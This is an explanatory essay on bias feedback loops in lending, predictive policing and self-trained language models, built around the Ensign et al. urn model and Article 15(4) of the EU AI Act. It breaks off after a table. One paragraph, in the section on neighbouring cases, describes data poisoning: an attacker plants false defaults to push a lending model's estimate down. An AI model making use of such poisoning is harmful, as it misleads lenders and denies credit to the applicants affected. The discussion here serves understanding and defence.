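# Bias feedback loops in AI systems that keep learning, and Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act

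## What a bias feedback loop is

A bias feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. This can happen wherever an organisation acts on a model's predictions and then uses the results to improve the model, as lenders, employers, hospitals and police forces do. Feedback can be useful, as when a thermostat uses the room's temperature to control a heater, but it causes problems when the data partly results from the system's own mistakes.

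*Bias in Algorithms* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2022) describes the basic chain, in which a model makes a prediction, someone makes a decision, and the observed result joins the training data for the next round. This chain can be divided further into five links.

1. Output: the model produces a score, a forecast or a ranking.
2. Action: a person or a machine acts on it.
3. Observation: the action affects what anyone gets to see.
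4. Record: someone stores those observations as data.
5. Update: the model learns from the data, and the next outputs follow from what it has learned.

Cutting any one link stops the loop. Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applicants. There is no loop if loan officers never receive the scores, or if they receive them but decide by some other rule. There is also no loop if the lender can find out how every applicant would have repaid, including those it refused, because its observations then no longer depend on its decisions. The lender could also break the loop by keeping repayment results out of the training data or by never refitting the model. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make the same point about retraining in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*: when a case enters the training data regardless of the decision, the data set grows but no loop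 runs through the model.

But cutting a link in the loop does not repair the model. A lender that stops updating a biased model keeps the bias and loses the chance to improve the model through further learning. Pagan and colleagues find that feedback can reduce bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it.

### Selective observation

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is selective observation, in which a system's own decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. Researchers usually call it the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the outcome a model is meant to predict. Bail is another much-studied case, since detaining a defendant makes it impossible to observe what they would have done if released, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains.

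The gap can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) covers 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them, or 86%, and nobody knows how those applicants would have repaid a LendingClub loan. The rejections were also uneven across credit scores, as none of the 180,903 applications with a score below 660 led to a loan.

An invented example shows what this does to a system that keeps learning. A lender serves two groups, A and B, and 90% of each group would repay. The lender does not know this, so it starts with ten trial loans to each group. Nine borrowers repay in group A, but by chance only seven do in group B. With a true repayment rate of 90%, seven or fewer out of ten would repay about 7% of the time. The lender approves only groups whose estimated repayment rate is above 80%, so it lends to group A, estimated at 90%, but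 not to group B, estimated at 70%.

After ten years, the lender's estimate for A is very precise, but its estimate for B is still seven out of ten because it never made an eleventh loan to B. Collecting more data does not help, since all of it concerns A. The lender's accuracy checks do not reveal the problem either, because it predicted that about 90% of its borrowers would repay, and about 90% did. If the early sample had instead overstated B's repayment rate, the error would have corrected itself, because the lender would have lent to B and the results would have brought the estimate back down to 90%.

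*On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) proves a version of this for hiring. In its model, firms have no prejudice, the two groups of workers are identical, and each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. An unlucky early sample can still lead firms to underrate the minority group, and if no firm then hires from that group, they never correct the estimate. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation.

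The loan example judges whole groups at once, which leaves out one way the loop can break. Because individual candidates differ, a firm choosing between one majority and one minority candidate will sometimes find the majority candidate weak enough to hire the other, and firms then start learning about the minority again. A larger majority pool makes this much rarer. In Komiyama and Noda's model, roughly ten majority candidates for each minority candidate, over a thousand rounds of hiring, are enough to make perpetual underestimation a substantial risk.

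A lender can stay stuck in the loop even if it scores applicants individually. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) studied lenders that approve everyone above a fixed cut-off. They proved that a lender that starts with too strict a rule can fail to reach the best one, however often it retrains, if its learning method changes decisions only in response to errors on the data it already holds. They propose accepting some applicants at every score, either by lot or by a rule such as approving every *n*th case. In the loan example, making twenty loans to group B would lift the group above the approval threshold about two times in three. On average, eighteen of the borrowers would repay, bringing the group's record to 25 out of 30, or 83%. However, the lender would have to make twenty loans that look unprofitable on its own figures.

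Lenders have a cheaper technique called "reject inference". *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes it as filling in the missing outcomes of refused applicants by statistical means, such as extrapolation. This may work tolerably when accepted and refused applicants resemble each other. But it adds no new observations of group B, so it cannot by itself show that the 70% was a fluke.

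### Preserving an error and enlarging it

So far, the loop has only preserved an error. The estimate for group B starts 20 percentage points too low and stays there. The error grows only if something in the cycle pushes the estimate further from the truth.

The action taken on a prediction can itself change the outcome. Suppose the lender charges group B a higher interest rate instead of refusing it loans. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use this case to explain self-fulfilling predictions: the higher rate adds to the borrower's burden, which can cause the very default that the model predicted. Suppose only 65% of group B repay at the higher rate. The lender retrains the model on this result and raises the rate again, and repayment drops to 60%. Each new estimate is accurate for the loans as priced, but 90% of group B would repay on group A's terms, and the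 gap between that figure and the estimate has grown from 25 points to 30.

An error can also grow when nothing in the world changes. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one type and the rest to another. The model has a single adjustable number, and increasing it raises predictions for the rarer type and lowers them for the common one. With complete data, the best permitted value is zero. But any value above zero makes the lender reject the common type, and retraining on accepted applicants alone then drives the number to its maximum, because evidence about the rarer type also changes the prediction for the common one. The lender in the loan example avoids this only because it keeps a separate tally for each group.

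Some actions prevent the predicted outcome. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients with a high predicted risk of readmission. The care keeps them out of hospital, so the records make the original predictions look mistaken.

### Two ways of continuing to learn

A model can continue to learn after release in two ways. In online learning, it changes with each new observation. In periodic retraining, developers deploy a fixed model, collect data for weeks or months, and then refit it. Kilbertus and colleagues note that updating after every decision is impractical in most applications, so periodic retraining is the norm.

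A feedback loop can form whether a system updates continuously or is retrained periodically, as the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights recognises. A lender that updates its model after every repayment and a lender that retrains once a year will both learn nothing new about group B. The schedule affects how fast an error can grow, and yearly retraining at least gives someone a chance to inspect the data before the model learns from them.

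Language models supply an example of each. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) examines models that take a small training step after every 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and so learn from their own writing while in use. Over a run of 128,000 tokens, the loop can close more than a hundred times. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) deals with the slower kind, in which each new model trains on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. In the idealised version, a newly trained model reproduces exactly the distribution of its training data. If a share *a* of those data is real and the previous model wrote the rest, it follows that

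error after retraining = (1 − *a*) × error before retraining.

When a tenth of the data is real, the error shrinks by a tenth each round, so after 22 rounds it is about a tenth of its original size. The error never shrinks if there is no real data, which is the case for Group B because the system gets no fresh evidence about it. The paper concludes that a relatively small amount of real data stabilises training even when synthetic text is abundant.

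### Three meanings of "bias"

In the loan example, "bias" has so far had its statistical meaning, the error in an estimate of 70% when the true rate is 90%. In public debate, the word more often means that a system gives worse results to one group than to another. Unlawful discrimination is narrower still, since it depends on who the groups are, how their treatment differs and whether the difference is justified. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (Deman, 2026) quotes the European Commission's 2021 definition, which combines the first two meanings by covering systematic errors that create unfair outcomes.

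A feedback loop can produce an error without producing a disparity between groups. For example, a music player might adapt to its only listener. The listener skips a jazz track because the phone rings, so the player stops offering jazz and never collects the evidence that this listener likes it. The player's estimate stays wrong, but there is no second group to compare, and nobody has a legal complaint.

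The lender's loop produces worse results for one group, but whether this is unlawful discrimination depends on facts that are not in the arithmetic. If A and B are customers who arrived through two different websites, the lender has probably just made an expensive mistake. If they are ethnic groups and the lender uses ethnicity as its criterion, this looks like direct discrimination. If they are postcodes with different ethnic make-ups, this may be indirect discrimination, which EU law allows a defendant to justify by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means.

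Unequal results can also occur without any error. If group B had really repaid at 70%, the estimate would be right and B would still get no loans. Selective observation also makes some inequalities hard to measure. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender comparing outcomes only among accepted applicants will miss the disparity among those it rejected.

### Four neighbouring cases

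If a bank trains a model on decades of prejudiced lending decisions and then never changes it, the model inherits bias from that training, but there is no feedback loop because it doesn't learn again after release. A loop forms across two versions if the bank later trains a successor on records that the first model's decisions shaped.

A recession that lowers repayment in both groups is an example of drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data. The model did not cause the recession, so this is not a loop, even if the lender responds by retraining the model. Barboza (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, observes that most definitions of drift do not distinguish which part of the process has changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) separates "performative drift", which a model's predictions induce, from "intrinsic drift", which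 has other sources, and notes that the two can occur together. If repayments in group B fall during a recession while the lender is also charging B more, the lender cannot tell from the repayment figures alone how much of the fall it caused.

Outsiders can also corrupt the training data on purpose, which is known as data poisoning. Poisoning can start a feedback loop but is not one by itself, because the false records come from the attacker and not from the model's outputs. If an attacker plants enough false defaults to push the model's estimate for group B below 80%, selective observation will keep the estimate down even after the attacker stops.

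The hardest case for the definition is a fixed model whose outputs change the records it later takes as inputs. For example, a model may use credit scores to decide on loans. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it gains a higher score, so the same unchanged model scores the next application more favourably. A refused applicant has no chance to raise their score this way. Pagan and colleagues call this a feature feedback loop, where "features" are a model's inputs. Language models that take their own earlier output as input can behave similarly. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models as agents, which are programs that call software tools. It found that leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made the models repeat that call word for word on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure, without any retraining in between. These are feedback loops without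 learning, so they fall outside the definition of a bias feedback loop, and a rule that covered only systems that continue to learn would miss them, even though the harm to a refused applicant can look much the same.

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, addresses feedback loops by name. The standard example is predictive policing. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol those areas, and the patrols help produce the next round of crime data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process mathematically.

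## Why predictive policing can fix on one area: the model of Ensign et al.

Ensign and colleagues modelled place-based predictive policing, which forecasts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them. They had in mind PredPol, a product used by police in Los Angeles and other American cities. Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. It is simple enough to prove theorems about, and a feedback loop can form in it even when the officer is unprejudiced and records everything accurately.

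### The urn

Each ball stands for one crime record, red for area A and black for area B. The urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones. Each day has three steps.

1. Draw a ball at random. Its colour decides which area the officer patrols.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in area A, or λ_B in area B.
3. Put the drawn ball back. If the officer discovered a crime, add one more ball of the same colour.

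With 60 red balls and 40 black ones in the urn, the officer has a 60% chance of going to area A. If the officer discovers crime there, a red ball is added, making it 61 to 40, and the next patrol is slightly more likely to go to A. Because of this selective observation, crime in B that day cannot add a black ball, since no officer is there to discover it.

Ensign and colleagues assume that the software keeps only a count of past crimes, that patrols discover crime at its true rate, and that patrols do not change that rate. At first they also assume that every record is a discovered incident, meaning a crime that police recorded because they were present to see it. They judge the outcome by whether each area's share of the patrols matches its share of the crime.

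### Equal crime rates

If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols, but the share in the urn doesn't tend towards half. Suppose the urn holds 60 red balls and 40 black ones when the officer next discovers a crime. The new ball has a 60% chance of being red, so the expected number of red balls is 60.6 out of 101, which is still 60%. The expected share stays the same for any starting mixture.

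The share eventually settles, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. The long-run share of patrols in area A is a random draw from Beta(n_A, n_B), where n_A and n_B are the starting numbers of balls. The mean of this distribution is the starting share, and the distribution narrows as the starting numbers grow. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes. Two cities with identical crime and identical starting records could therefore end up with very different patrols.

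With a longer history, the old records decide the outcome. In the data Ensign and colleagues used, two areas of Oakland, California, had 609 and 379 incidents. If crime were in fact equal in the two areas, the first would get about 61.6% of patrols in the long run, and in 95% of cases its share would end between 58.6% and 64.7%. Patrolling for longer would not bring the share to 50%. The error would persist without growing, as it does in the lender's estimate for group B.

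### Unequal crime rates

When the rates differ, the urn does have a direction. Let x be area A's share of the balls. The urn gains a red ball with probability xλ_A, which raises the share in proportion to 1 − x. It gains a black ball with probability (1 − x)λ_B, which lowers the share in proportion to x. The average daily movement is therefore proportional to

f(x) = xλ_A(1 − x) − (1 − x)λ_B x = (λ_A − λ_B) x(1 − x).

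This is a special case of a quadratic that Renlund (2010) derived for two-colour urns in general, in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*. Renlund proved that the share converges to a point where f(x) is zero and that, if there are two such points, it converges to the one where f slopes downwards. There, the share tends to move back after a small push in either direction. The exception is the urn with equal rates, where f is zero everywhere and the limit is the random draw described above.

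Here f is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Suppose officers discover crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. Then f(x) = −0.01x(1 − x), which slopes downwards at 0 and upwards at 1, so A's share of patrols goes to zero in the long run, although its correct share is 10/21, or 47.6%. This is a runaway loop, which drives a system towards a single answer regardless of the true proportions.

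The theorem covers only the limit, and a rough calculation shows how far away that limit can be. Ignore chance and let both counts grow at their average rates. Each count then grows in proportion to its own size and its own crime rate, so that

(growth of n_A) / (growth of n_B) = (10/11) × (n_A / n_B),

which means that n_A grows as n_B^(10/11). The odds of a patrol in A rather than B are n_A / n_B, and these shrink as n_B^(−1/11). They halve only when n_B has grown by a factor of 2^11, or 2,048. If each area starts with 100 records, B gets two-thirds of the patrols once it has 204,800 records and A has 102,400. A single officer would need about 7,900 years to collect them. With rates of 10% and 30%, the same shift takes less than three years.

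The approximation correctly describes the long run. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) proves the same growth law for urns with random additions, which is the case here because a patrol may find nothing. The count for the area with less crime grows as a power of the number of draws, and the power is the ratio of the two rates. So when two areas have similar crime and long records, the runaway is certain in theory but would happen too slowly to notice in any real deployment, where the starting records would matter far more.

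### Adding reported incidents

Police also record incidents that residents report, and these can enter the data wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give reported incidents a weight of w and discovered incidents a weight of 1 − w, and assume both occur at the true crime rate.

Let A be the area with less crime. Two quantities describe the competition between the sources: D = (1 − w)(λ_B − λ_A), the weighted gap in discoveries, and R = w(λ_A + λ_B), the weighted flow of reports. Renlund's quadratic becomes

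f(x) = Dx² − (D + R)x + wλ_A.

It is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, so it crosses zero exactly once in between, and A's share of patrols converges to

x* = [D + R − √((D + R)² − 4Dwλ_A)] / 2D.

If areas A and B have crime rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and the weights are equal, then D = 0.1, R = 0.2 and x* = (0.3 − √0.07) / 0.2, or 17.7%. Area A has 25% of the crime, so it gets about seven-tenths of the patrols its share of crime would justify. Its share of patrols stops falling at 17.7% because A then supplies 17.7% of new records, about 0.059 a day compared with 0.273 for B.

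The same formula gives A's share of patrols at other weights.

| Weight on reported incidents | Rates 0.10 and 0.30 | Rates 0.10 and 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 17.7% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 24.0% | 47.5% |
| 100% (correct share) | 25.0% | 47.6% |

Giving any weight to reports keeps the model from fixing entirely on one area. If the two areas have similar crime rates, even a small weight removes most of the distortion. If the rates differ widely, a large distortion remains unless reports get most of the weight. Ensign and colleagues point out that this is awkward for predictive policing, because forecasts are most useful where crime rates differ.

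### The repair

The urn goes wrong because the number of discoveries in an area depends on patrols as well as crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some discovered incidents. After each discovery, they draw a second ball from the urn and add the new record only if the two balls differ in colour. An area that gets 90% of the patrols then loses 90% of its discovered incidents, and an area that gets 10% loses 10%.

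The probability of adding a red ball on a given day is now x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the probability of adding a black one is (1 − x) × λ_B × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B whatever the current mixture. As new records accumulate, the starting records make up less and less of the total, and A's share converges to the correct value, λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

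Survey statisticians have long used a related method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952), which corrects for unequal chances of selection by weighting each observation by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample. An incident from an area with 90% of the patrols would count as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one from an area with 10% would count as 10. These weights are in the ratio of one to nine, as are the chances of keeping a record under the discarding rule (10% and 90%). Weighting uses every record, whereas discarding loses at least half of them when the crime rates are equal. But discarding needs no change to the forecasting software, because it only filters the data going in.

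Reported incidents need no such correction because they do not depend on where the officer went. When the data include both kinds of incident, Ensign and colleagues discard only discovered incidents and give full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

### The Oakland simulations

PredPol is more complicated than an urn. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, describe its method, which they adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks. The software divides a city into squares of 150 by 150 metres and gives each one a score made of two parts:

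expected crime = background rate + aftershocks of recent crimes.

The background rate reflects how much crime the square has had over the past 365 days. Each recent crime adds an increase that fades exponentially. Every morning the software re-estimates the model on the latest records, and officers receive a map of the 20 squares with the highest scores. The method does not account for the effect of police activity on crime.

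Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with both the urn and PredPol's forecasting model, reusing data from an earlier Oakland simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (Top1) first with the area that had the second most (Top2), then with a randomly chosen area (Random). Top1, Top2 and Random had 609, 379 and 7 past incidents, but their estimated rates of drug use were much closer, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols are to be proportional to drug use, Top1 should get 56.7% of them when paired with Top2 and 61.0% when paired with Random.

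Ensign et al. ran the urn 1,000 times for each pair, over 1,000 simulated days. To imitate PredPol's limited memory, they gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. When they used only discovered incidents, the simulations for both pairs converged towards sending every patrol to Top1. In the comparison with Random, Top1's share had little room to grow because it started with 98.9% of the records. With equal weights on discovered and reported incidents, the error was smaller but remained. The formula for x* puts Top1's share at 59.9% against Top2 and 65.9% against Random. After the repair, the urns settled around the correct shares.

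Forgetting old records probably speeds up the runaway considerably, because each new ball changes the proportions more when the urn stays small by losing old balls. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without forgetting, but in the no-chance approximation used above, Top1's share against Top2 after 1,000 days is about 94% with forgetting and 70% without.

The researchers also ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself for each pair of areas. Each day, the software trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for both areas. The police were then sent to one area at random, with probability proportional to its predicted rate. The results varied widely from run to run and did not converge to the correct shares. When the researchers applied the discarding rule to the incidents, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares, though they remained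 noisy. Without the rule, adding reported incidents did not fix the problem.

The evidence for a runaway is weaker for PredPol than for the urn. The proofs cover urns that keep every record. Ensign and colleagues know of no theorem for urns that drop old records, so the evidence for those comes from simulation. The PredPol runs, which covered two pairs of areas and one type of crime, show that feedback can make the forecasts unreliable and that filtering the data helps. They do not show that PredPol must send every patrol to one area.

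### Where the assumptions may fail

Whether the runaway is a failure depends partly on the police force's goal. If the force wanted one officer to discover as many crimes as possible, sending that officer to the area with the most crime every day would be the right policy. In the long run, the urn ranks the two areas correctly when their crime rates differ, but it gives the wrong proportions. Its records eventually show almost no crime in area A, which will mislead anyone who uses them to measure crime or to divide a larger force.

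Ensign and colleagues expect the repair to generalise to cities with more than two areas, but the two-ball rule does not do so as it stands. Suppose three areas have crime in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2. The rule keeps a fraction 1 − p of the discoveries from an area with share p, so the shares settle where (1 − p) × (crime rate) is the same for every area. This gives shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, but the correct shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. Inverse weighting avoids the problem because it makes each area's expected contribution equal to its crime rate, however many areas there are. The feedback loop does not seem to depend on having only two areas. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols across Baltimore and found them less evenly spread among neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day.

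Both forms of the repair also require every area to have some chance of being patrolled. The simulated PredPol meets this condition because a coin toss determines where officers go. If officers patrol only the top 20 squares on a map, the condition fails, because a square that never makes the list produces no discovered incidents to weight.

Deterrence would work against the loop. Mohler and colleagues found that patrols using the forecasts reduced crime in Los Angeles by an average of 7.4%, whereas the urn model assumes no reduction. In the example with discovery rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, suppose that daily patrols would cut an area's discoveries by a fifth, and less frequent patrols would cut them by less. As B got more patrols, its discovery rate would fall and A's would recover. B's share of patrols would settle at 71%, where both rates are about 9.4%. That is more than B's original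 52.4% share of the crime would justify, but A would still be patrolled.

The most doubtful assumption is that discovered and reported incidents track crime. Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but it happens on the street in A and indoors in B, so a patrol is twice as likely to notice it in A. The unrepaired urn sends every patrol to A. The repaired urn sends two-thirds of them there, because it recovers the ratio of discoveries and cannot detect that the ratio of crimes is different. Reports can mislead in the same way if residents of one area are less willing to call the police. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solutions might not work under such conditions.

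The choice of crime matters for the same reason. The software in the Los Angeles trial forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and it learned from crime reports. Victims often report these offences, but drug use seldom has a victim to report it, so a simulation based on drug crime probably gives discovered incidents more influence than they had in that trial. Lum answers this objection in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, an American non-profit. Lum explains that the Oakland data already combined arrests with reports that led to no arrest, and that the researchers chose drug crime because public health surveys give an independent estimate of where it occurs. Lum also argues that any police data will reflect uneven police attention and uneven reporting by residents.

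## What simulations, a field trial and other uses of AI show

Lum was defending an article written with William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016), which contains two experiments. In the first, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime and noted which parts of the city it would have flagged on each day of 2011. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimates based on a national health survey showed similar levels of drug use across Oakland. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. It reproduced a bias already in the police records, but the experiment had no feedback loop because the simulated patrols added nothing to those records.

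In the second experiment, Lum and Isaac raised the number of observed crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police, and added the extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted and untargeted areas then grew larger than it had with the original records. This result depends on the assumption that officers would find 20% more crime where they were sent, but Lum points out in the HRDAG FAQ that it does not depend on the drug-use estimates being right.

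### Which conditions produce a loop

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights varied the conditions in a 2022 simulation that used artificial data for an invented city. It assumed that police records include a third of all crimes and that a patrol makes police five times as likely to detect a crime.

The Agency's first simulation had two neighbourhoods with equal crime, one of which started with 80% of the patrols. When patrols followed each neighbourhood's share of recorded crime, that share stayed at 80%, much as it would in the urn. The Agency then replaced this rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning classifier, and after about 40 weeks one neighbourhood had every patrol. A runaway loop formed even when the neighbourhoods started out equal. In ten runs, the classifier sent all patrols to the first neighbourhood in five and to the second in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some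 runs and more than 400 in one. The Agency attributes the loop to the classifier overreacting to random variation in the records. The classifier sends more patrols to the neighbourhood where recorded crime happens to be higher, and they find crime there, which adds records that seem to confirm the mistake.

Reports from residents weakened the loop when people in both neighbourhoods were equally willing to report. But when residents of one neighbourhood reported crime more than twice as readily as residents of the other and crime was nearly equal, most patrols went to the neighbourhood with less crime. Even without reports, most patrols could go to the neighbourhood with less crime if crime was easier to see there.

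The second simulation used an earthquake-style model like PredPol's and concentrated patrols on a fixed number of top areas. Five of 25 areas began with 50% more recorded crime than the others, although true crime was the same everywhere. After a year, the model's estimates had risen for those five areas and fallen for the rest. Even when the starting records were accurate, the top areas ended up with inflated estimates. Starting conditions largely determined the outcome, although they had mattered least in the first simulation. A likely reason is that an area starting outside the top group had little chance of entering it.

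*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* is closer to real policing because it replays Baltimore's crime records over 300 days from January 2019. In the simulation, police are more likely to discover a crime when more officers are in the neighbourhood, and the software learns from what they discover. The study compares PredPol with hot-spot mapping, an older method that marks areas where recorded crime is dense. One version of the map uses the latest month of records and another uses a year or more. Each method runs in eight settings, which differ in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether the software also receives reported incidents.

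On average, PredPol's patrols discovered the largest share of crime in seven of the eight settings and were the most evenly spread across neighbourhoods in six. But their spread became less even over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the one-year map. Patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol learned from aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it learned from all crimes. The shift towards white neighbourhoods is the opposite of what Lum and Isaac's Oakland results would suggest.

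It is hard to tell how much of this change came from feedback. Baltimore's crime pattern was also changing during the 300 days, and the software learned from discovered crimes in every setting, so the study has no run without a feedback loop for comparison. Its literature review describes a 2022 experiment by Chapman and colleagues that included such a run. When crime was scattered at random, hot spots formed only when patrols influenced the data.

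### Learning only from reported crime

PredPol's developers responded to the Oakland simulations by saying that their product used neither arrests nor drug offences. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested whether learning only from victims' reports removes the bias. They used a 2014 survey that asked roughly 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

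The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes. Each day for 189 days, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre-wide squares in the city where it predicted the most crime. The researchers repeated this 50 times with new simulated crimes.

The district of Usaquén had the highest rate of victims and the lowest rate of reporting. On average, the model placed 20% as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it placed 126% as many as it should have. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy before the model would pick it. A simple moving average of past crime counts had similar errors, so the errors do not seem specific to PredPol's method.

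Patrols did not affect the data in this simulation, so the simulation tests biased input and not a feedback loop. A loop could still form if heavy patrolling made residents more or less willing to call the police, but Akpinar and colleagues did not simulate this.

### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from real patrols. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests during the Los Angeles trial of PredPol's method, which ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly given a map of 20 squares from either the software or a police analyst, without knowing which.

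The ethnic mix of arrests across each division was almost the same on both kinds of day. These are the shares among Black, Latino and white people arrested:

| Division | Map | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 11.5% | 68.9% | 19.6% |
| Foothill | Software | 10.8% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 14.9% | 57.4% | 27.6% |
| North Hollywood | Software | 14.9% | 57.5% | 27.6% |
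| Southwest | Analyst | 66.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% |
| Southwest | Software | 67.3% | 30.0% | 2.7% |

There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the marked squares on software days as on the other days, 326 compared with 169 after adjusting for unequal numbers of days. The software's squares also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same under both kinds of map in two divisions and lower under the software in Foothill.

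The published version discloses that Brantingham and Mohler, two of its three authors, co-founded PredPol and were its directors. That is a reason to want an independent replication, but a random draw assigned the maps, and anyone can check the arithmetic because the arrest counts are public.

The division-wide comparison is of limited use because only about 3% of the arrests on analyst days and 6% on software days took place inside the marked squares. Even a large change there would barely alter a division's totals. There were also few arrests inside the squares to compare. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analysts' squares and 76% in the software's. Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in ethnic mix across the three divisions' squares. But a rough 95% interval for the difference in the Black share of arrests in Southwest runs from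 4 percentage points lower under the software to 17 points higher, which does not rule out a substantial effect.

Researchers can also learn little about a loop from equal shares, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same division and the records from both went into the same crime history. Suppose the software's patrols had distorted that history, and Black people's share of arrests had risen from 60% in the first month to 70% in the last. If analysts and software both relied on the distorted records, the share could have risen equally on both kinds of day. Comparing the two would then show no difference. To detect a loop, researchers would need to track where the forecasts and patrols went over time and compare this with places whose records the software had never influenced.

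The system in the trial kept learning, but mainly from victims' reports, so patrols had much less influence on its data than in the Oakland simulations. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to systems that forecast arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

The news site Gizmodo found 5.9 million PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server, covering 38 American cities and counties from 2018 to 2021. The Markup (2021) analysed them and found that in 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas that the software targeted less than the median area or not at all. The same was true of most Black residents in only four. The targeted neighbourhoods also matched existing patterns of disproportionate arrests.

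A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a model that copied old records once and had no effect on new ones. Telling them apart requires knowing whether officers followed the forecasts and whether their patrols then changed the records. The Markup sent more than 100 public records requests, but most agencies refused to provide any data. In the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in a forecast area were about as frequent on days with a forecast as on days without one. Only one department provided more than a few days of records on how officers responded to forecasts, and those records were too sparse to trust.

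So the deployed system's forecasts were skewed, but nobody has shown from these data that the patrols it prompted caused or enlarged the skew. Later data from Los Angeles will not resolve this, because the city's police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

### Language models trained on their own text

Researchers can close the feedback loop completely by training a language model on text it generated. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did this with a small open model of half a billion parameters. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions. They then had it generate new biographies, trained it on them and repeated the cycle five times.

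The researchers tried two ways of generating text. In the "seeded" version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the "few-shot" version, the researchers gave it three human-written examples and it wrote a new biography. After each round, they gave the model unseen human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap below is a score, where higher is worse, based on how much the model's success rate differed between men's and women's biographies in the same profession. The exam is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

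| Round | Gender gap, seeded | Exam, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | Exam, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

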